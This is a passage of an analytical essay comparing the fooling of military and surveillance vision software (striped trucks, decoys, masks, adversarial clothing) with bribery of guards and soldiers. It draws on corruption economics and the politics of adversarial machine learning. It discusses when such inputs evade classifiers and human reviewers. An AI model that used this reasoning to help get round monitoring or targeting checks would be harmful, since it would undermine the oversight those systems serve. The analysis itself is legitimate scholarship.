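No public source gives a hit rate for striped trucks, or for plain ones for comparison. The available figures are counts of strikes and launches. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, cites 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles that analysts identified in May 2026, continuing a rise that began in January. That was almost entirely before the stripes appeared. 24 Канал's *ВСУ массированно запускают милдстрайк Hornet по россиянам* (2026), from early September, reports that Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 Hornets in three months.

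These two figures can't show what share of Hornets hit a truck. Dividing the first by a month's worth of the second gives about 4%, but the figures cover different months, the first includes strikes by other types of drone, Hornets also attack other targets, and analysts can count only the strikes they can see. The trend in strikes can't show whether the stripes work either. Ukraine reports a sharp increase in strikes on transport routes, depots and command posts (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, 2026). If strikes kept rising after June, the larger number of launches could explain it even if the stripes were hiding some trucks.

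Videos of burning striped trucks would show only that the paint sometimes fails, which nobody disputes, and a lack of such videos would be weak evidence that it works. If 2% of Russian trucks had stripes and the stripes did nothing, a month with 130 strikes on trucks would include two or three on striped ones on average, but about 7% of such months would include none by chance. Nobody outside the Russian army knows the real share of striped trucks, so even this rough comparison can't be made.

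A hit rate might not show the paint's effect in any case, because if the paint works, the software never labels the truck, no attack takes place and no miss is recorded. The London police have the same problem with faces that their cameras fail to match. Ukraine is better placed than the police to measure the effect because some of its drones send back video. Kuzyakin says that Ukraine uses the satellite links on its Hornets to watch them at work. An analyst could count the striped and plain trucks in that video and see what share of each the software had labelled. Ukraine has probably done something like this without publishing the result.

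A Russian transport unit would have little reason to wait for proof that painting its trucks works. If painting a truck costs 1% of the truck's value, the paint pays for itself by saving one truck in a hundred. That calculation changes if the stripes also attract human operators. A unit commander cannot easily find out which effect is larger, because a truck can arrive safely without anyone in the unit knowing whether a drone passed over it.

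### Who chooses the target in late 2026

How well the stripes work depends on how much of the target selection software does, and accounts of that differ. Kostiuk and colleagues found in February 2026 that AI in this war mainly sped up data processing, target identification and navigation, while people kept control of lethal decisions. The Azov officer said in June that a drone could recognise a target and attack it "without the involvement of the operator", but that his unit's policy was to leave the decision to a person. In July, *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (Radionavigation Laboratory, 2026), from Humphreys's group at the University of Texas, still described battlefield drones as flown by remote human operators.

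By autumn, some reports described the technology differently. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), published in September by the Ukrainian news agency УНН, said it could not yet fully replace the operator. An October report by Radio Svoboda, RFE/RL's Ukrainian service, was headlined "Found it, struck it. Already without an operator" (translated). It quotes a man who says the AI can detect a target from a kilometre away, before he can see it, and puts a square around it. A Russian military Telegram channel quoted by Lenta.ru in August said that Russia's AI drones could find vehicles even under trees, though the channel has an interest in saying so. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027.

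These accounts suggest that by late 2026 software usually found the target and a person usually approved the strike. The experimental Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia is one exception. Nobody has published the share of strikes carried out without human approval.

An operator who approves every strike may still never look at a truck that the software has not labelled. If he is flying one drone and watching its video, he will probably see the stripes himself. But RFE/RL notes that the Hornet's design could let one person oversee several drones at once. An operator watching four screens would depend much more on the software's labels. The paint could therefore become more useful as operators take on more drones, unless someone retrains the software first.

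Decoys should benefit too, because a busier operator has less time to notice a drooping wing.

### Maurin's proposal

Maurin builds a general doctrine on this possibility. He argues that sensors now cover the battlefield so thoroughly that hiding no longer protects troops who have to move. Instead, he says, they should feed the enemy false targets and signals, coordinated from the smallest unit up to the corps, to mislead both the software that sorts the data and the officers who read it. He proposes measuring success by whether the enemy spends more responding to a decoy than the deceiver spent on it, and whether the deception gives the deceiver more freedom to act.

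His own evidence is the fake radio call, which fooled soldiers, and he only proposes that decoys could also fool classifiers. He expects that effect to fade. A new kind of decoy may work at first, but a system trained on confirmed examples will learn to label it as a fake.

Even then, Maurin suggests, the decoy would use up some of the enemy's attention or computing capacity before the system rejected it. He calls this a hypothesis too, and it is the weaker half of his case. Talanov's argument about doubt has some force because a human analyst can spend several minutes rejecting a fake. A detector processes every frame whether or not there is a decoy in it, so rejecting one takes almost no extra computation. The loss would be real only if doubtful cases went to a person for review, because the decoy would then take up that person's time.

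Ukraine may be able to settle part of this without waiting for a battle. If its investigators recovered the model's weights as well as the code from the Zaporizhzhia drone, they could run the model on aerial footage of real Ukrainian launchers and their wooden and inflatable copies, and count how often it labels each a launcher.

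## Whether deceiving a machine does what bribing a soldier does

A bribe to an enforcer is money or a favour that someone gives a guard, police officer or soldier so that he will break his orders in the giver's favour. Economists sometimes distinguish between collusive and extortive corruption, as Soreide and Rose-Ackerman (2017) explain. In collusive corruption, the official and the payer secretly cooperate for their common benefit, which can help a weak actor get round a rule. In extortive corruption, the payer feels compelled to pay, often for something he was allowed to do anyway. The two are hard to separate in practice, and many payments at checkpoints have elements of both.

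### What a bribe can buy

A bribe most obviously buys passage. Diego Bonillo, an officer at the Otay Mesa crossing between Mexico and California, let cars carrying drugs through 15 times between October 2023 and February 2024, according to the Times of San Diego. The US Department of Justice (2025) describes a Border Patrol agent named Jimenez who expected about $20,000 for letting vehicles through his lane.

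Both men also sold information. Jimenez told the smugglers what was happening at his checkpoint, and Bonillo once warned traffickers that police were following one of their drivers. HSToday's *Ex-CBP Officer Sentenced for Opening His Inspection Lane to Cartel Drug Smugglers* reports that Bonillo and a colleague named Garcia texted their shifts and lanes to the traffickers in an emoji code. Another officer, Leonard George, told traffickers when he was on duty, according to the Department of Justice.

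Some officers gave active help. The Department of Justice says a smuggling organisation paid one officer, Omar Moreno, $4,000 a person, and that a camera recorded him in February 2024 escorting two people through a crossing in Texas without inspection.

Several of these deals were repeated, which made them far more valuable than a single lucky crossing. All these cases ended in convictions, but nobody knows how many similar deals were never discovered, so court cases can't show how often such deals fail.

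In Afghanistan, bribes helped remove whole units from the war. The Washington Post reported that from early 2020 the Taliban offered money to some of the government's lowest-ranking officials in exchange for government forces' weapons. The deals began in villages, spread to districts and provincial capitals, and ended in negotiated surrenders in August 2021. The Taliban also used threats, as the title of VICE's *‘Money or Bullets’* suggests. SIGAR, the US government's watchdog for Afghan reconstruction, puts more weight on the American decision to withdraw, which destroyed the morale of soldiers and police who had long depended on US forces. Both explanations may be right, since soldiers who expect to lose will probably accept smaller bribes.

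### Truck drivers in Aceh

The best measurements of payments at checkpoints come from the Indonesian province of Aceh. For *The Simple Economics of Extortion* (2009), Olken and Barron had local surveyors ride with truck drivers on 304 trips between November 2005 and July 2006. Drivers usually travel with an assistant, so officials apparently did not notice the surveyors. They recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments to police, soldiers and weigh station attendants. The payments averaged about $40 a trip, or 13% of its cost, which was more than the driver and his assistant earned together.

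| Average trip | Meulaboh road | Banda Aceh road |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 637 km | 560 km |
| Checkpoints | 27 | 11 |
| Paid at checkpoints | $21.90 | $5.20 |
| Paid at weigh stations | $6.70 | $10.90 |
| Paid to join convoys | $16.50 | $11.60 |
| Paid for coupons and protection | None recorded | $4.50 |

Only a few cooperative firms took part, so the averages may not hold for every truck on these roads. Watching the payments was still much better than asking about them. Drivers the researchers interviewed around the same time reported paying more than twice what the surveyors saw.

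At a typical checkpoint, the driver handed over between 55 cents and $1.10, or a packet or two of cigarettes, and drove on. The officer insisted on more in only 13% of cases. A driver who paid nothing risked a beating, a long delay or a ticket. Officers mentioned a specific violation in only 21 of 5,387 exchanges, so Olken and Barron consider the payments closer to extortion, or a toll, than to bribes.

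Payments at weigh stations were closer to real bribery. About 84% of the trucks were more than 5% over the legal weight, but only 3% of those received a ticket. The other drivers paid the attendants instead, on average 36 cents more for each extra ton. But two-thirds of the trucks that were not overweight at all also paid.

Drivers could buy lenient treatment at one weigh station before they left the city of Medan. A criminal organisation sold them a dated coupon for about $16.30, and they then paid a flat $5.50 at the station, however heavy the truck was. Without the coupon, a driver paid about $18.50, plus $1.20 for each ton of excess weight beyond the first ten. For a truck 25 tons overweight, the coupon saved the driver nearly $15.

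Officials also adjusted their prices to what a driver could afford. Drivers paid less if their truck was more than about 12 years old or carried cheap cargo. This made the system more accessible to poor drivers but also let officials take more from everyone else.

If accurate cameras had replaced these officials, overweight drivers could not have bribed their way out of penalties, and law-abiding drivers would not have had to pay. Most drivers in Aceh would have both gained and lost, because they paid bribes at the weigh stations and tolls everywhere else.

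### Why a guard takes the money

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, gave the classic account of why enforcers take bribes. Olken, in *Corruption Lecture*, sets out their model in a few lines. A guard earns a wage w and could earn v in another job. Someone offers him a bribe b. With probability p his superiors find out, and he loses both the bribe and the job and has to live on v. Otherwise he keeps w and b. Taking the bribe and refusing it are equally attractive when

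w = p · v + (1 − p) · (w + b)

which rearranges to

w − v = b · (1 − p) / p

If superiors detect one bribe in ten, the job has to pay a premium over the alternative of nine times the bribe to keep the guard honest. If they detect half, a premium equal to the bribe is enough. Syracuse University's *Money and Politics* also subtracts a "dishonesty cost", the discomfort of having taken a bribe, so a badly paid guard may still refuse.

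Closer monitoring reduces corruption but does not eliminate it. In Olken's experiment on village road projects in Indonesia, the usual chance of a government audit was 4%. Officials in randomly chosen villages were told that an audit was certain, and 19.2% of road spending went missing there, compared with 27.7% elsewhere. Those officials also gave more of the jobs to relatives, which the auditors did not check. They were stealing from budgets rather than guarding roads, but a guard who is watched more closely might also look for a favour that nobody monitors.

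High pay can backfire if superiors sell the job. Becker and Stigler suggested charging new enforcers an entry fee, so that honest ones would have a lot to lose without being overpaid overall. A police sergeant in Kabul told VICE that officers had paid many thousands of dollars for posts at his station. But the station stood beside a main road into the capital, and the officers were presumably paying for the many opportunities to demand bribes there.

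The equation applies to the people who maintain the watchlist, repair the equipment and read the alerts, but not to a camera, which earns no wage and has no use for money. According to HSToday, Garcia, the border officer with the emoji code, sometimes falsely claimed technical problems to get round a requirement. Someone in charge of a machine enforcer could make the same false claim.

Bribes also preserve a little of the law's deterrent effect. Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, compare a bribe to a penalty that the offender pays to the enforcer instead of the state. Because heavier trucks in Aceh paid more, the bribes still discouraged overloading slightly. A driver who fools a camera pays nobody, so he gains more than he would by paying a bribe and has less reason to obey the rule.

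### What would have to be true

For deceptive inputs to replace bribes for weak actors, five things have to be true:

1. They can obtain an input that works without having access to the model.
2. It works in the field.
3. It keeps working after the system's owner discovers it.
4. They can tell whether it worked.
5. No person behind the machine undoes the effect.

Anyone can get a mask, some paint or a sheet of plywood. Computed patterns that work are harder to get, since patterns meant to hide road signs succeeded in only two of 30 combinations on production cars. An umbrella pattern did mislead commercial drones whose software its designers had never seen, but the designers could first test several patterns on the drones, which a protester can't do with a police camera. Bribery requires money and a willing guard, but no technical skill.

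In the field, only decoys have well-documented effects, mostly against radar or people watching video. Plain masks probably prevent some matches, but nobody has published a success rate for patches, painted faces or striped trucks in real use.

Most disguises may stop working once they are discovered, because developers can retrain their models to recognize them, as they did for masks and could do for striped trucks. Decoys should last longer because they copy the real target. Bribery also tends to continue after it is discovered. Bonillo received a 15-year sentence, but other officers can still accept money. In Aceh, surveyors kept recording payments after their early results became the main story in the provincial newspaper.

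A driver who pays a guard knows within seconds whether the bribe has worked, and the guard will say if he wants more. Someone hiding from a camera, such as a protester wearing makeup, usually gets no sign of whether it worked and so learns almost nothing from the attempt. An army can learn from its decoys, because a missile that hits one leaves a crater where it stood.

People can undo only some of these effects. Reviewers who see only alerts cannot correct a missed face, but officers near the camera can sometimes order someone to remove a mask. A false target has to fool any reviewer as well as the machine.

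Decoys come closest to meeting all five conditions. A dummy launcher can make an enemy waste a missile, but it can't get a traveller through a checkpoint as a bribe can. Disguises are meant to do that, but they meet fewer of the conditions. Two of the conditions matter less to a traveller who needs to pass only once, because she doesn't need an input that keeps working after it is discovered, and she may accept the uncertainty.

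### One traveller, two checkpoints

A man wanted by the police might try to bribe the guard at a checkpoint on the only road out of a province. He will have to pay more than the Acehnese drivers did, because the guard risks more by releasing a wanted man than by ignoring a heavy truck. If the guard accepts, the man drives on and knows he is through. The guard may also tell him about a patrol farther along the road, and both will know the price when he comes back. If the guard is honest, he will arrest the man, now for bribery too. Even a corrupt guard is a witness who could later sell him to the police or demand more money.

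If the guard is replaced by a camera that compares drivers' faces with a watchlist, a mask can stand in for a bribe only where the barrier lets people through by default. If the barrier stays open unless there is an alert, the man gets through when the software misses his face. If it opens only for a face the software recognises, as a passport gate does, hiding his face doesn't help. He would have to pass for a particular person with permission to travel, which is usually much harder than avoiding recognition.

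If the man in the mask drives through without being stopped, the mask may have worked, or his name may not have been on the list. The software may also have matched him and alerted officers farther along the road. He cannot know which until something happens to him.

Repeated crossings make the difference larger. Bonillo opened his lane 15 times. If a disguise worked 90% of the time and the crossings were independent, it would work for all 15 only about 21% of the time. For an even chance of getting through all 15, it would have to work more than 95% of the time.

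The disguise is still the better choice in some circumstances. The guard may be honest or too expensive to bribe, or there may be no guard. A guard who does take bribes can raise his price if the traveller looks desperate, and he might talk afterwards. A man who has to cross once, at a barrier that is normally open, could reasonably prefer the mask, while a smuggler with a weekly delivery should prefer to bribe the guard.

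### What a fooled camera goes on doing

A bribed guard works against his employer for as long as the deal lasts, and he can leave a truck out of the log. A camera that misses a face can still record the vehicle, the number plate and the time for the police, who can search the pictures again with better software if they keep them. A guard might also let the truck through without a bribe because he knows the driver or dislikes his orders, but a camera has no sympathy to appeal to.

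Deception can also shift the harm to someone else. A face recognition system may match a face in makeup to a stranger, a missile aimed at a decoy may hit the village beside it, and a drone retrained to accept more vehicles as military may misidentify school buses. The person who fools a model does not control whom its mistakes harm, whereas a bribed guard can let one car through and treat the next one normally.

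A bribe is easier to confine to one person than a model's error is, but bribes still have victims. The cars in Bonillo's lane carried fentanyl, heroin and methamphetamine. In Aceh, 42% of the trucks were more than 50% overweight. Olken and Barron cite a standard engineering estimate that road damage rises with the fourth power of a truck's weight, so a truck 50% over the limit would do about five times as much damage as one at the limit, and everyone who uses the road would be worse off.

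### Many cameras with one model

The average truck on the Meulaboh road passed 27 checkpoints and had to satisfy the officials at each. If a camera replaced the officials at each checkpoint, and a disguise had an independent 90% chance of working at each camera, the driver would get past all 27 only about 6% of the time. If the cameras ran copies of one model, the disguise exploited a flaw in that model, and conditions were the same everywhere, it would work at all 27 or at none, so his chance would be 90%. Real cameras running the same model would still differ in height, angle and light, so his chance would lie somewhere between 6% and 90%.

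Guards do not share a flaw in this way. Each guard in Aceh had his own price, and paying the first did not help with the second unless someone had organised a convoy or a coupon to cover both.

Shared software also makes repair easier, because once the owner has retrained the model, a single update can end the disguise at every camera. Corruption among guards is much harder to remove, as Indonesia found when it withdrew more than 31,000 soldiers and police from Aceh under a peace agreement. Olken and Barron studied how officials responded when the withdrawal reduced the number of checkpoints. On the part of the Meulaboh road in the neighbouring province, where no troops had left, officials started to charge more. The researchers estimate that cutting the number of checkpoints by 80% reduced what drivers paid at them by only 51%.

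The number of people using a disguise probably determines whether the shared weakness or the shared repair matters more. Suppose each use has a one in 1,000 chance of revealing the disguise to the system's owner. Someone who uses it once a day can expect it to last nearly three years. If 1,000 protesters wear it on the same afternoon, the owner has about a 63% chance of discovering it that day. A weakness that is cheap and easy to exploit may therefore last longest for those who keep it secret, which doesn't help a protest movement that wants to protect thousands of people. Bribes don't stop working through repeated use in this way. Frequent drivers in Aceh even seem to have paid slightly less than occasional ones, perhaps because they knew the going price at each checkpoint.

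Updates can be slow and incomplete. One police force may install a new version while another keeps the old one for years. An update can also introduce a new weakness to every camera that receives it at once. In the laboratory, a night detector acquired such a weakness from retraining on too little footage.

The owner could avoid a shared weakness by running different models on different cameras. A traveller would then need a disguise that worked on all of them, but the owner would have several models to maintain.

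### Fewer people to bribe

Removing people from these systems might make bribery harder and crude disguises more useful, because there would be fewer people to pay and nobody to notice a cardboard box moving across a field.

Removing human observers helps people who use disguises mainly where those observers currently see more than the software flags. A guard who watches the whole scene would notice the box, and a drone pilot who watches the whole video would notice the stripes. But removing a reviewer who sees only alerts doesn't help someone the software has already missed. Decoys also work better when nobody checks a target before the strike.

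Reviewers also protect innocent people. If officers had not caught the ten false alerts in London, ten people would have faced whatever action the system took next.

The prediction about bribery does not account for the people who still add names to the watchlist and delete them. One of these people could be worth more to a trafficker than every guard on the road, because one deletion works at every camera. That person could therefore attract a much larger bribe, and by Becker and Stigler's equation the state would have to pay him much better or watch him more closely to keep him honest.

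Olken and Barron's model of pricing implies that such a person might even charge less in total than a long row of guards. Let P be the total a driver pays to complete the road, as a share of the most that any driver would pay, and let the number of drivers fall in a straight line as P rises, reaching zero when P is 1. If n guards each set a price without regard for the others' income, the total comes to

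P = n / (n + 1)

With a single seller (n = 1), P is 1/2, and half of the drivers who would use a free road still travel. With 27 guards, P is 27/28, and only one in 28 of those drivers still travels. P is higher with 27 guards because each guard ignores the business the others lose when he raises his price, whereas a single seller bears the whole loss himself.

A poor driver can offer cigarettes to the guard he meets at the roadside, but he may never get the chance to bribe whoever edits the watchlist, even if that person is cheaper, because he has no reason to know who it is. A trafficking organisation with $20,000 to spend has a better chance of finding out. Automation could therefore put bribery out of reach for weak actors but not strong ones. This would not happen everywhere, because middlemen can connect small payers to a central seller. In a pilot survey on the road between Jakarta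 and Bandung, Olken and Barron found that most drivers' payments were already going to police officials and linked criminal organisations in monthly instalments.

### Who gains from a model that is easy to fool

Engineers usually treat anyone who fools a model as an attacker and try to stop them. Albert, Penney and colleagues argue in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) that these defences can help governments suppress dissent. They borrow the political scientist James C. Scott's term "legibility" for the way states turn complicated local life into something officials can record and monitor. Face recognition makes a crowd legible, and making the technology harder to fool removes one way people in the crowd can resist.

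They illustrate the danger with an imagined contest in which each side's moves are reasonable, but everyone ends up under more invasive surveillance than before. Protesters wear masks, so the state adopts software that can recognize covered faces. The protesters change to patterned clothing, and the state hardens its models with a publicly available toolkit. When they try specially printed glasses, the state stops relying on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk.

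Albert and colleagues admit that the example may seem far-fetched, and only part of it has happened. Software did get better at recognizing masked faces, but this was because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Hong Kong and Britain responded to masked protesters with laws instead. There seems to be no documented case of a government adopting gait or iris recognition because protesters had defeated its cameras with computed patterns.

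The argument also depends on how well the inputs work. Bruce Schneier, one of the paper's authors, now regards adversarial clothing as mostly security theatre. If he is right, hardening a model against such clothing does dissidents little harm. Hardening it against ordinary masks harms them more, because masks are cheap, familiar and at least partly effective.

The main objection to leaving models weak is that criminals and armies can use the same inputs. A camera that misses a masked protester will also miss a masked bank robber, and no engineer can build a weakness that works only for people with good motives. Albert and colleagues accept this and propose that companies distinguish between customers instead, by refusing to sell to governments with poor human rights records or to help them harden systems against protesters. Products could also record how customers use them, or shut down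 when they detect misuse. They concede that voluntary measures of this kind have had limited success in restraining the spyware industry.

Choosing customers carefully would help most when a company supplies a custom defence to one government, but it would do little about a published toolkit that any government can download. It also would not help in a city like London, where one camera may scan both marchers and people wanted for violent crimes. A democracy that wants the camera to find the wanted people but not the marchers would do better to limit where police can use it and whom they can put on the watchlist than to hope that only the marchers know how to fool it.

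The best-documented users of these inputs in the field are the Russian and Ukrainian armed forces, which also weakens the idea that deception is a weapon of the powerless. Ukraine has far less money than Russia, and its wooden launchers suggest that decoys can help a weaker army against a stronger one. But Ukraine has factories, engineers and captured weapons to study, so it is not weak in the way a protester is. The Taliban, who did not yet control a state, bribed and threatened the enemy's soldiers.

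### Hiding and resisting

Torin Monahan, who studies surveillance and communication, objects to anti-surveillance camouflage even if it works. In the National Communication Association's *Resisting Surveillance Through Art* (2015), he argues that projects such as Adam Harvey's CV Dazzle treat surveillance as inevitable and leave individuals to adapt to it. Harvey's project compares people to animals that need camouflage to survive, and Monahan thinks this implies that anyone who fails to adapt may deserve to become prey.

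He also objects to the idea that surveillance affects everyone alike. Police watch some groups, such as young people in cities, much more closely than others, and welfare recipients may have their purchases tracked. Pictures of privileged white models in "tribal-themed face paint" draw attention away from these differences. For the models, being hard to identify is a game they can stop playing, while people whom the police already regard as threatening cannot change that by removing makeup.

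Monahan similarly criticizes clothing that artists presented at a 2010 fashion show, including reflective underwear meant to spoil photographs taken up women's skirts. Such products make women responsible for protecting themselves and normalize the harassment. In *Confronting Privilege in Resistance*, Monahan (2019) asks whether such camouflage can transform systems of oppression. Keyes (2021), in *Now You See It*, more bluntly calls anti-surveillance makeup an individualistic fashion statement passed off as effective resistance.

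In his 2015 article, Monahan assumed that CV Dazzle prevented systems from identifying people in public, which is more than the tests support. This strengthens his conclusion, since makeup that does not hide its wearer has even less to offer a political movement. But his standard is demanding, because someone who covers her face on the way home from a march may only want to avoid a visit from the police, and she can succeed without transforming anything.

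By Monahan's standard, bribery fails as well. A driver who hands over a dollar gets past the checkpoint but leaves it standing for the driver behind him. Monahan would prefer people to expose powerful institutions, for example by collecting and publishing data on people killed by police. Olken and Barron's survey had a similar effect. They announced early results at a press conference in April 2006, and the provincial newspaper led with the story for four days and ran its own exposé of bribes on the Meulaboh road. About two weeks after the press conference, the number of checkpoints in Aceh began to fall, eventually by more than a quarter. Estimates of the effect vary with the method of calculation, but because of the publicity, each driver on the road may have faced several fewer checkpoints.
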